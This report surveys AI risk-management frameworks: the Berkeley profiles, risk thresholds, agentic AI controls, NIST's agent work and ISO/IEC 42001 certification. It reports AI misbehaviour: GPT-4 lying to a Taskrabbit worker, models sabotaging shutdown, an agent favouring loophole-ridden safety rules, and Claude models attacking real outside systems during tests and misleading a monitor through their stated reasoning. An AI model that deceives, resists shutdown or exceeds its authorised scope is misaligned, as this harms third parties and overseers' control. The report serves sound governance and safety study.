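Under Govern 2.1, NIST asks organisations to document who does what in managing AI risk. Barrett and colleagues extend this from one company to the whole supply chain. Under their rule, an organisation takes on a risk-management task if it has enough information or ability to do something useful about the risk, or substantially more than others in the chain. The rule also applies if there is a reasonable belief that the organisation might have that information or ability, or if it has the opportunity to develop the ability. A company that can afford to hire biologists, for example, can't decline a task because it has none.

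Under this rule, the upstream developer usually runs the tests that need direct access to the model or its training data. That developer should also foresee misuse, take precautions, and pass on what it learns, including near misses, to downstream developers and independent auditors. The downstream developer works out the risks of its own setting, asks for information it lacks, and reports serious flaws to the upstream developer. The rule is easy to apply to a company that puts a chatbot on its website. Three harder cases show how far it works.

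Suppose a software firm fine-tunes a general-purpose model (trains it further) on records of chemical reactions and sells the result to drug companies. The upstream developer tested the original model for help with chemical weapons but has never seen the firm's data. Barrett and colleagues point out that fine-tuned versions often have capabilities the original lacks, so the earlier test results may no longer hold. Under the rule, the firm should test the new version, since it knows the data and controls the product. But the specific guidance is softer. It says that firms making "substantial" extensions should "consider" following the upstream guidance, and a small firm could decide that its extension wasn't substantial. The upstream developer would still have duties, because it could foresee that customers would fine-tune its model for chemistry and might be able to inspect the data if the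 training ran on its own servers.

The rule is harder to apply to a model with downloadable weights, because once the weights are public, the developer can't shut down the systems that other people build with them. It makes more sense to apply the rule just before release, when the developer still has every ability that it is about to lose. Otherwise a company could shed its responsibility by giving up its ability to act. Barrett and colleagues in effect take this approach, because they want developers to reach sufficient confidence about safety and misuse before they publish weights. After release the rule has little force, since someone who downloads a model to strip out its safeguards may know more about the resulting risk than anybody else but is very unlikely to reduce it.

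When a model stays inside the company, the developer has all the information about its risks and all the ability to manage them, so it has all the responsibility. Barrett and colleagues explicitly include such models because people with access could still misuse them. No customer or outside researcher will notice if the developer neglects the work, so the guidance on a company's internal structure matters most for these models. Barrett and colleagues suggest "three lines of defence", in which the research team manages the risks of its own work, a separate risk team oversees it, and internal audit checks both. The research team reports to the chief executive, while the risk team and the auditors report to the board. Barrett and colleagues also repeat NIST's advice to protect whistleblowers.

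The rule does not specify which company should act when two have enough information to do so, and each can assume that the other will. This overlap is better than a gap in which neither has any duty, but a contract between them would still have to specify who runs which test.

### Foreseeable uses, misuses and impacts

For Map 1.1, Barrett and colleagues want developers to identify reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses, whether or not the model has an intended purpose. Their examples of misuse include disinformation, illegal content, and help with cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

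The method comes from the 2022 paper, in which Barrett and colleagues suggest identifying beneficial uses by brainstorming, reading about similar systems and looking at how competitors use theirs. For misuse, they borrow from computer security, where engineers write "abuse cases" that describe how an attacker could exploit a program. The team collects possible cases from published lists of attack techniques and from its own red-teaming. For each case, it notes whether an adversary would be attacking the AI system, such as by tricking a model into revealing private data, or using the system to attack someone else, such as by having it write a virus. The cases then go into the company's ordinary risk records.

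The team should look for uses early in the project and for misuses at every major stage, and should revisit both at least once a year. The profile widens the group that does this to include social scientists and historians, who may notice how a system could interact with institutions outside the company. Under the profile, developers should also learn from misuse they detect after release. These steps don't settle what counts as "reasonably foreseeable". A developer that looks hard will foresee more than one that doesn't, so its model will seem riskier on paper.

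Developers then work through who could be affected, from individuals and vulnerable groups to democratic institutions and the environment. For individuals, the profile has example questions drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948:

| Articles | Rights | Question for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Non-discrimination and equality before the law | How could biased data or unfair decisions affect equal protection? |
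| 3 | Life and personal security | How could the system's decisions affect them? |
| 12 | Privacy | How could somebody use the system for surveillance? |
| 18 and 19 | Thought, religion, opinion and expression | How could the system affect people's freedom to speak or worship? |
| 20 and 21 | Association, assembly and a part in government | How could the system affect them? |
| 23 and 25 | Decent work and an adequate standard of living | How could the system affect them, including by replacing workers? |

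The human-rights questions, such as the one on privacy, help identify harms that depend on who uses a model and how widely. A language model's ability to summarise messages is ordinary and useful, and no test for dangerous capabilities would flag it. But a government that intercepts millions of messages could use the model to read them all, a job that would otherwise need an enormous staff.

The questions all begin with "how could", so a developer can't answer just "no", but it could still answer each in one sentence and do nothing more. In 2022 Barrett and colleagues made the same questions part of a longer process, based on the UN's principles for business and human rights. In that process the company also does the harder work of acting on the harms it finds, checking whether its response worked, and giving people a way to complain and obtain a remedy.

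### How bad it could be

Map 5.1 calls for assessing the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. Barrett and colleagues stress magnitude, especially for catastrophic or irreversible harms, because a developer that ranks risks mainly by likelihood will put rare disasters last.

For rating magnitude, they refer to a five-level scale in the 2022 paper, which Barrett and colleagues adapted from a NIST guide to information-security risk:

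- Very low: negligible effects.
- Low: limited effects, such as minor financial loss or minor harm to people.
- Moderate: serious effects, including significant harm to people but no deaths or life-threatening injuries.
- High: a severe or catastrophic effect, such as loss of life, major financial loss, or an organisation that can no longer perform one of its main functions.
- Very high: several severe or catastrophic effects.

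The scale comes from information security, where it may be enough to know that an incident could kill somebody. But an AI failure that killed one person and another that killed a million would both involve "loss of life", and the scale has only one level above that. In the profile, Barrett and colleagues partly address this by suggesting that developers also estimate possible deaths or lost years of healthy life. They note that such estimates can reveal that some scenarios are orders of magnitude worse than others.

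The 2022 paper also includes "accrued" risks, which are improbable in the short term but become likely if exposure continues. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a developer that assesses only the coming year will estimate the risk at 1%, but the chance of at least one disaster in 20 years is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

Besides the scale, Barrett and colleagues list factors that could make harm significant, severe or catastrophic. One is correlated failure, as in the example of the 100 hospitals. Correlated bias is similar. An applicant unfairly rejected by one employer's software can apply elsewhere, but that won't help her if every employer's software has the same bias. Other factors include damage to trust and democratic processes, misuse in weapons, direct physical harm through robots, and large job losses.

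Deception is especially important because it can undermine the other steps. Barrett and colleagues cite an episode from OpenAI's account of testing GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Testers gave the model goals of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down, and told it to use a worker from Taskrabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps bots off websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model said it had a vision impairment, though nobody had specifically told it to lie. Barrett and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers deliberately trained models to behave deceptively and then could not remove the behaviour with standard safety training. Both cases were artificial, since people had supplied the goals or the training, but they show that a model can deceive and that a developer can't rely on training to remove the tendency.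 If a model can also tell when it is being tested, a good result may show only how it behaves during tests.

Loss of control can happen in several ways. A developer may specify a goal badly, for instance by rewarding a news feed for the time people spend on it, so that it learns to serve extreme content. A model may learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. A system may escape its restricted environment and copy itself to another computer, or improve its own code until its developer no longer understands it.

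Barrett and colleagues expect greater harm when more of these factors are present, especially when they interact. For example, a model that deceives its testers is more worrying if it can also copy itself. But they don't weight the factors, and say only that a later version may include a scoring system. Two careful developers could therefore rate the same model differently.

### Thresholds and the margin of safety

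NIST's Map 1.5 leaves the organisation to decide which risk ratings are too high, but Barrett and colleagues limit that discretion in two ways. They say the organisation's policy should prevent inadequately mitigated risks that have a substantial probability of significant, severe or catastrophic outcomes. They also say the developer should consider broadly recognised ideas of what is unacceptable to users, communities and society, as well as its own appetite for risk. The thresholds can be numbers, descriptions or both, and they apply to development as well as deployment.

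The profile's example concerns AI agents, systems that pursue goals by taking actions. A developer might rule out any agent that meets two conditions: it is capable enough to cause physical or psychological harm, and it has a substantial chance of not following human intentions correctly, in a way that nobody can currently prevent or detect well enough. This limit is stricter than it looks because an agent doesn't need to be very capable to cause psychological harm. The decision therefore depends mostly on the second condition, and so on what the developer takes "substantial" to mean.

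For models that may have unknown properties, Barrett and colleagues suggest a margin of safety, a buffer between the worst plausible failure and the threshold. Engineers similarly build bridges to hold far more than the posted weight limit. In a hypothetical case, a company decides not to release a model that lets novices complete half the steps of a dangerous procedure. Its testers measure 35%, and the company thinks more skilled prompting might add ten points, so the worst plausible result is 45% and the buffer is five points. If better prompting actually adds sixteen points, the model is over the limit without the company knowing. The profile doesn't specify how large a buffer should be, and it asks developers only to "consider" having one.

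### Who supplies the numbers

Barrett and colleagues tell developers to set thresholds but let them choose the numbers. A company could adopt all nine steps, choose a very high threshold and release a dangerous model. The Berkeley group was aware of this problem. In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, published by Tech Policy Press, members of the group called for standards that include unacceptable-risk criteria, laws that make those standards mandatory, and regulators with the authority and resources to enforce them.

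In February 2025, a month after Version 1.1, five of its eight authors went further. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, wrote partly in response to a pledge by 16 AI companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies had promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable", which here means much the same as "unacceptable". The paper has recommended thresholds for eight kinds of risk, and most leave something for the developer to decide:

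| Risk | Threshold, in shortened form | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The model is substantially more useful for malicious weapons work than the internet, scientific literature and manuals | How much is "substantially" |
| Cyberattacks | It can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, or opens up new kinds of target | What counts as sophisticated |
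| Autonomy | It can copy itself, carry out key steps in improving AI models, or substantially speed up AI research | How much faster |
| Persuasion | It outdoes existing methods of fraud, or its misinformation causes immediate severe harm | What counts as severe |
| Deception | It can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators | How often, and about what |
| Toxic content | It complies with requests for illegal toxic content | Whether one case is enough |
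| Discrimination | Its bias exceeds accepted industry standards and leads to substantial disparities | Which standards |
| Economic disruption | It can displace many jobs without adequate support, leaving large groups destitute | How many jobs |

This removes some of the developer's freedom. A company can no longer set a threshold for weapons and ignore deception, and it has less choice of baseline. Raman and colleagues say that measuring each new model only against existing ones is a slippery slope, and they reject this approach particularly for models with downloadable weights, which nobody can withdraw. With internet search as the fixed baseline, the last of the five companies in the earlier marginal-risk example would have to report the whole increase in risk.

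Raman and colleagues are also more specific about margins, and would set the threshold at a "substantial" increase in risk, before it becomes "severe". They argue that some thresholds should ignore a model's safeguards because users can get round them so easily. For models with downloadable weights, they suggest a demanding limit, about halfway to the level of a human expert. They report that leading models already matched people with doctorates in biology and chemistry on knowledge, though not in carrying out an attack.

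Raman and colleagues also address uncertainty in test results. A developer can compare the threshold with a study's average increase or with the upper end of its confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. In a hypothetical study, 100 novices attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task using only the internet, and 10 succeed. Another 100 also have the model, and 22 succeed. The increase is 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 22. If the threshold is 20 points, the model passes when the developer uses the average but fails when it uses the upper end. Raman and colleagues treat an interval that contains the threshold as a reason to run a larger study. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 7 to 17, and the model would pass on either measure.

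The 20 points in that example are invented because Raman and colleagues don't give a figure. They say they do not draw red lines, and their sample thresholds contain placeholders such as "x%" and "y%". The closest they come is a note on discrimination, where they write that a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 in the outcomes of two groups typically indicates little disparity. If a lender's software approved 60% of one group and 45% of another, the ratio would be 0.75, outside that range. But the range marks where disparity starts to matter, not where it becomes intolerable. In some cases, crossing one of their thresholds would only trigger stronger risk management rather than require stopping.

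Raman and colleagues want thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. Most of their own thresholds don't meet this standard, because two honest evaluators could look at the same study and disagree about what counts as "substantially more useful". The threshold for toxic content is precise if a single case is enough to cross it, but then almost every model would probably cross it, because users can get round safeguards so easily.

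Raman and colleagues leave the numbers out because they don't think researchers or companies should settle them alone. People differ in how much risk they will accept, and damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford might be catastrophic for a poor one. In a survey of AI experts that they cite, between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set such thresholds. Raman and colleagues want regulators to decide how much harm society will accept, and developers to prove that their models stay below that level. Regulators had little to base such a decision on when the paper came out, and research since then has not settled the matter. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, August 2025) still found it unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate. For now, a company that sets its threshold at a 5-point increase in novices' success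 and one that sets it at 20 points can both say that they follow the Berkeley recommendations.

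## The Berkeley profile for AI agents

In February 2026 the Berkeley group published a second profile, the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile. It covers AI agents, which plan a series of steps towards a goal, use tools such as web browsers and payment services, and act without a person directing each step. Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman, Deepika Raman, Krystal Jackson, Evan R. Murphy and Charlotte Yuan wrote it. All except Yuan also worked on the 2025 profile with the nine baseline steps. The trade publication PPC Land described the agentic profile in detail in *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026).

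### Why guidance for models doesn't cover agents

Madkour and colleagues keep the AI RMF's four functions and subcategory codes and add guidance where agents differ from other systems. They describe most existing frameworks as "model-centric" and think these still largely apply to agents. But such frameworks can leave out the tools and environments an agent can access, the messages agents send one another, and the infrastructure they run on.

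Madkour and colleagues write that an agent's risk is more than the sum of its functions. For example, suppose an office agent has permission to read the customer database, summarise documents and send email. A tester who checks each ability separately would find nothing wrong, but an agent that misunderstands its task could use all three to email a summary of customer records to a stranger. Madkour and colleagues want red teams to test combinations of abilities, as well as groups of agents, since an agent that is safe alone may do harm when it works with others. Tests should also include bad conditions, such as partial system failures and tight deadlines. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, similarly recommends assessing the whole sequence of an agent's actions rather than only the final output.

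PPC Land counts seven categories of risk in the profile and describes these six:

| Category | What agents add to the risk | Some of the recommended controls |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Feedback loops amplify bias, and some people have better agents than others | Continuous auditing of behaviour, partly by other AI systems |
| Privacy and security | Agents that remember earlier tasks can leak more, and a compromise can spread between agents | Minimal access to personal data, encrypted logs |
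| Misinformation | One agent's false output becomes another agent's input | Human approval before an agent publishes anything |
| Malicious use | An agent could automate several stages of an attack | Minimal access to tools, tasks split among agents |
| Human-computer interaction | People supervise less and trust human-like agents too much | Mandatory review of risky or unusual actions, fewer human-like features |
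| Loss of control | Agents act faster than people can respond, resist shutdown, or copy and modify themselves | Isolation, layered oversight, emergency shutdown |

Loss of control is the most severe category and has the longest guidance. It also covers deception. Madkour and colleagues give the example of an agent that helps draft its own safety rules and quietly favours rules with loopholes.

### Degrees of autonomy

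The profile has six levels of autonomy, from L0, where a person is in direct control, to L5, where the user only observes. Madkour and colleagues want oversight to increase with the level. Agents at L4 and L5 need emergency shutdown, full activity logs and permissions tied to defined roles.

An agent's level of autonomy depends on how someone deploys the model as well as on the model itself. A coding agent that asks before every change has little autonomy, but the same agent has a lot if a company lets it work overnight and publish the result. The upstream developer may not know which setup its customers have chosen. Madkour and colleagues therefore divide the work. Model developers should build defences suited to an agent's autonomy, and corporate buyers should demand disclosure of the autonomy level and write safeguards for agents into their contracts. End users should set clear objectives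 and read the approval requests they receive.

Autonomy level alone is a poor measure of how dangerous an agent is. An L5 agent that sorts holiday photos can do less damage than an L2 agent with access to a company's bank account, and a company that set its controls by level alone would overlook the risk from that access. The profile partly accounts for this by recommending real-time failure detection, particularly for agents that have extensive abilities and take high-stakes, irreversible actions.

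### The main controls

- Limited permissions. An agent gets only the access it needs for its task, a rule that security engineers call least privilege. Developers should also divide complex tasks so that one compromised agent can do limited damage. Where they can't adequately follow an agent's reasoning, they should treat it as untrusted and run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.
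- Human approval. A person approves any communication with the outside world and reviews high-risk or anomalous actions. Under Map 3.5, checkpoints can also depend on how long an agent has worked unsupervised, how many calls it has made to other software, or whether it has asked for something outside its scope.
- Logging. The system automatically records the agent's dealings with tools, data and other systems, and the reasoning behind them. Such logs can amount to continuous surveillance of users, so developers should record only what safety, security and accountability require, and delete it after a fixed period.
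- Monitoring. Automatic alerts go out when an agent departs from expected behaviour, malfunctions or nearly causes an accident. Developers report incidents to oversight bodies and add them to public databases.
- Shutdown. Certain events, such as access to systems outside the agent's scope, trigger an automatic shutdown, which can be partial or complete. People keep a manual method as a last resort. Before restarting the agent, they investigate the cause and decide what to fix.

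Human approval is the hardest of these to scale. If an agent takes 3,000 actions a day and a person needs a minute to check each, checking a day's actions takes 50 hours. Madkour and colleagues propose three tiers, in which automated monitors handle routine actions, people review anomalies and high-stakes decisions, and a senior committee takes the most critical cases. If the monitors refer 2% of the actions to a reviewer, checking those 60 takes an hour. But the reviewer never sees a harmful action that the monitors have classed as routine.

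### Do the controls assume a cooperative agent?

*Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a Stanford Law School post, calls the Berkeley profile the most comprehensive public framework for agents but argues that some of the profile's controls assume the cooperation they are supposed to secure. The writer promotes a competing catalogue of 48 controls.

There are three main objections to the profile. First, a checkpoint that depends on time or the number of calls may come after the agent has made the important decisions. Second, emergency shutdown may fail against an agent whose goal gives it a reason to avoid being shut down. One critic points out that the profile cites tests in which models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100. Stopping one agent also may not stop others it has passed work to. Third, developers set permissions in advance, although Madkour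 and colleagues note that an agent's scope can expand and contract as it works.

The first objection is fair for the checkpoints in Map 3.5 but not for the whole profile. The profile recommends requiring approval before an agent publishes something and validating an agent's plans before it carries them out. The objection about agents that pass work to other agents seems the strongest, because a company can't be sure it has stopped every agent working on a task unless it knows which ones they are.

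The critic's alternatives have some of the same weaknesses. One alternative is a filter that permits only approved actions, but somebody has to list those actions in advance too. The post also has no test results showing that the 48 controls work better.

It is more useful to ask whether each control would still work if the agent did not cooperate. An agent can ignore an instruction to stay off the internet, and its explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong. Removing its network access works whatever the agent intends, provided the access really has been removed. Madkour and colleagues appear to recognise this, since they want evaluators to assess the protections outside the model's reasoning before they assess the model's resistance to manipulation.

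Madkour and colleagues concede that methods for measuring emergent behaviour, deception and long-term harm are underdeveloped, and that alignment, the work of making agents hold to intended goals and values, is still a young science. Human oversight may stop working once agents act too fast for anyone to review, or know more than their supervisors. Managing an agent's risks also takes more resources than managing those of a general-purpose model, and competition may lead companies to spend less on it than they should.

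### The incidents in Anthropic's security tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three outside organisations. In August it found a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

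All four incidents occurred in exercises built by the same outside partner, Irregular. The models had to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional organisation's network. The prompts described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet connected, and neither company knew. No prompt specified which systems were in scope. The models also ran without the safeguards of the released versions, which is normal when measuring what a model can do.

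The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 kept concluding that everything was simulated, despite strong evidence against this, and its actions affected 15 outside systems. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real. That may have been luck, because it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points.

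In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It changed its mind in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), where it said the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to risk harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's statements. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the exercise. METR, an independent evaluation group, agreed to investigate with access to transcripts and staff.

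The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as one problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures. A supply-chain problem explains how the models got out, but not why some continued after encountering evidence that their targets were real.

### Which recommendations would have helped

Isolation is the most obvious measure. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The idea wasn't new in 2026, since Barrett and colleagues had already listed escape from a restricted environment among the ways to lose control of a model. More importantly, both companies already meant to isolate the models. Somebody needed to check that the internet was actually disconnected, and a document that only recommended isolation would not have been enough.

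Either company could have checked, but each could assume that the other had. Berkeley's 2025 rule on responsibility leaves this gap. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the way the environment was configured. It now asks partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the isolation before every security evaluation.

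Real-time monitoring with automatic shutdown would probably have helped most, because it doesn't depend on anyone knowing about the misconfiguration. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there was time to intervene. One of the profile's shutdown triggers, access to systems outside the authorised scope, fits these cases closely, but someone would have had to define the scope first, and the prompts didn't define it. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards, though it monitored some high-risk tests live. It has since introduced a monitor that blocks attempts to probe or leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

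The logs made it possible to find the incidents, but Anthropic took about seven months to discover the one from January. Logs of a model's reasoning can also mislead the monitor that reads them. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model had stated that everything was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. This supports the Stanford critic's general worry about controls that rely on cooperation, although there is no evidence that the model was trying to fool anyone.

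Clearer instructions might also have helped. Anthropic now tells partners to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). The claim was false because there was a connection, and it may have made real systems look simulated, whereas an instruction would still have applied. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. But Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet, so instructions are a weak control on their own.

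Two other incidents show the limits of advice on isolation. OpenAI's models got out of a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw, which no document could have named in advance. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet, which the testers had deliberately let it use. A rule requiring isolation would have prohibited this test as designed.

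A document also could not have given the models better judgement. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe, and its later investigation found no single cause. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement, but a developer would still need the other controls.

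### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST began its own work on agents at about the time the Berkeley profile came out. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public in January 2026 for methods of measuring and improving agent security, as ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) records. In February the center launched the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which has three parts:

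- support for voluntary standards led by industry, and for American leadership in international standards bodies
- work with developers on open protocols, the shared rules by which agents communicate with each other and with other software
- research on security tests and on how agents prove who they are

The initiative began with requests for advice, including a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation and planned listening sessions with particular sectors. Identity matters because an agent often works through someone else's account. If it uses an employee's login, the records show the employee's name, and the company can't revoke the agent's access without also revoking the employee's. Madkour and colleagues similarly suggest linking agents to real people or companies.

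NIST has since published more on agents, though it may not count all of it as part of the initiative. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued for a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft report on adversarial machine learning that classifies attacks on agents and ways to reduce the damage. The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

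The publication closest to the summer's incidents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for AI in general (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). According to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026), the agencies were thinking especially of unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards.

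The ten practices are voluntary and range from preparation to public reporting. Several address what went wrong in Anthropic's tests. Developers should give agents clear limits on their task, restrict network access to an approved list where possible, send any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway, and test these controls before relying on them. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", which is a reason not to rely on a single setting.

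The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits. The word "implicit" matters because Anthropic's prompts had told Claude to attack something without saying what was off limits. If the definition covered only explicit limits, a developer could have argued that no agent had broken a rule.

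Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims exposed. The agencies ask developers to set up a channel for reports from affected outsiders and to coordinate with them after an incident, but an organisation can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its first account, and neither had detected the activity.

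## ISO/IEC 42001 certification of AI developers

An organisation can hire an independent body to certify that its processes meet the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI. When a company claims to follow the NIST or Berkeley profile, by contrast, usually nobody outside the company has checked. CEPA, a think tank, lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the certificate holders and calls the standard AI's "first global trust mark".

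### What the standard contains

ISO and the IEC published the standard in December 2023. The requirements in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) are in clauses 4 to 10:

- Clause 4, context. The company works out its role (developer, provider, customer and so on), who has a stake in its AI systems, and which activities the management system will cover.
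- Clause 5, leadership. Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
- Clause 6, planning. The company assesses its AI risks, decides how to treat them, assesses its systems' impact on people and society, and sets objectives.
- Clause 7, support. This covers resources, staff competence, communication and records.
- Clause 8, operation. The company carries out the assessments and treatments.
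- Clause 9, performance evaluation. The company monitors results and audits itself, and top management reviews the findings.
- Clause 10, improvement. When the company fails to meet a requirement, it fixes the failure and removes the cause.

The standards for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001) have the same structure as ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that already uses one of them can extend its audits and reviews to AI.

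According to its introduction, ISO/IEC 42001 "avoids specific guidance on management processes" and leaves companies to bring in other standards, such as ISO/IEC 23894 for risk. Clause 4 requires a company to consider the intended purpose of its AI systems, which is as hard for the developer of a general-purpose model as meeting Map 1.1 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

Annex A is a reference list of 38 controls under nine objectives. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*, an online summary, lists their subjects as policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use, and third parties. The life-cycle controls probably matter most for a developer of general-purpose models, since they include testing. The contents list of Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* names safety in Annex C, among the objectives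 a company might choose. Annex C is only informative, so no company has to choose safety.

A company doesn't have to use all 38 of the standard's controls. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and justifies each inclusion and exclusion, and it may add controls of its own. A firm that builds products on someone else's model could leave out a control on collecting training data because it collects none. An auditor should reject the same exclusion from a company that trains its own models.

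NIST's Generative AI Profile has no equivalent of ISO/IEC 42001's statement of applicability. But companies normally show this statement to their auditors and not to the public, so outsiders learn little from it. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* says the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", so two certified companies may have quite different ones.

### Impact assessment and ISO/IEC 42005

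ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment as well as a risk assessment, because a company could assess risks thoroughly and still concentrate on risks to itself. For instance, a model that writes convincing scam emails may cost its developer very little, while the people who receive the emails lose their savings. The impact assessment is a formal, documented process for identifying, evaluating and addressing effects on individuals, groups and societies.

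ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on AI system impact assessments. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), ISO/IEC 42001 governs all of an organisation's AI activities and leads to a certificate, while ISO/IEC 42005 is a method for assessing a single system and does not lead to one. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* goes too far in stating that a company conforming to 42001 "will use 42005", because the first certificate holders passed their audits before ISO/IEC 42005 came out and must have used some other method.

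### A certification audit, step by step

Suppose a developer trains a language model and sells access to it (the company and its details are invented).

1. Scope. The company puts its chatbot and the model behind it in scope but leaves out its research laboratory. It has to document this choice, and the auditors will not look at the laboratory.
2. Preparation. The company writes its policy, its risk and impact assessments, and its statement of applicability. It also audits itself once, as clause 9 requires. One of its rules is that the head of safety signs off each model update after reading the red team's report.
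3. Document review. Sensiba's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, an audit firm's page, calls this stage 1. The auditors find that the sign-off rule names no deputy for when the head of safety is away. The company has time to fix this before the next stage.
4. Main audit. In stage 2, the auditors check whether the company does what its documents describe. They interview staff, on site or remotely, and look at samples. The company released 30 updates last year. The auditors pick five and find one without a signature.
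5. Findings. The auditors record a non-conformity. It is minor if the missing signature was a lapse, and major if the sign-off process has broken down. The company must resolve major ones before it can have a certificate. For minor ones, a credible plan is usually enough.
6. Corrective action. Adding the missing signature isn't enough, because ISO/IEC defines corrective action as eliminating the cause and preventing a recurrence. The company changes its release software so that no update can go out unsigned.
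7. Certificate. The certification body reviews the file and issues a certificate. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a comparison of three AI governance documents, it is typically valid for three years.
8. Surveillance. The auditors return every year for a smaller check, and the company needs a new full audit when the certificate expires.

The auditors in step 4 were rather lucky. If three of the 30 updates lacked a signature, a random sample of five would have a (25 × 24 × 23) / (30 × 29 × 28), or about 57%, chance of including none of them. An audit can therefore find no problems even when there are a fair number of failures. Certifiers know this. For example, on an ISO 9001 certificate for Google, EY CertifyPoint refers to the "inherent limitations of sample-based certification assessments" and disclaims any assurance about the company's performance.

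### Who checks the auditors

ISO writes standards but doesn't inspect companies. Private certification bodies do the audits, and a national accreditation body checks the certifiers. According to AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, the certifier for Amazon's cloud business is Schellman, an American firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. The board belongs to an international forum whose members recognise one another's certificates. CEPA reports that Britain's national accreditation service approved its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, the British Standards Institution, in January 2026.

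Certifiers of all management systems follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. Under it, Schellman has an independent committee to safeguard its impartiality and a public directory for checking whether a client's certificate is still valid. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for the competence, independence and procedures of bodies that certify AI management systems. These requirements are intended to make a certificate mean the same thing whoever issued it. Competence is probably the most important of them, since an auditor with a background in information security may not be able to tell a serious attempt to break a model from a token one. AWS and Anthropic got their first certificates from Schellman before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, so their audits were not subject to these AI-specific rules.

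Even accredited certifiers have a conflict of interest, because the companies they assess choose and pay them. A certifier known for refusing certification would presumably lose some clients. The same problem exists outside AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading developers, discusses the risks of "auditee pays" models and the alternatives in an appendix.

### Anthropic's certificate

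Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that it had received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman. It described the certificate as independent validation that it had "a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks". The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) lists the certificate in an entry created or renewed on 21 October 2025.

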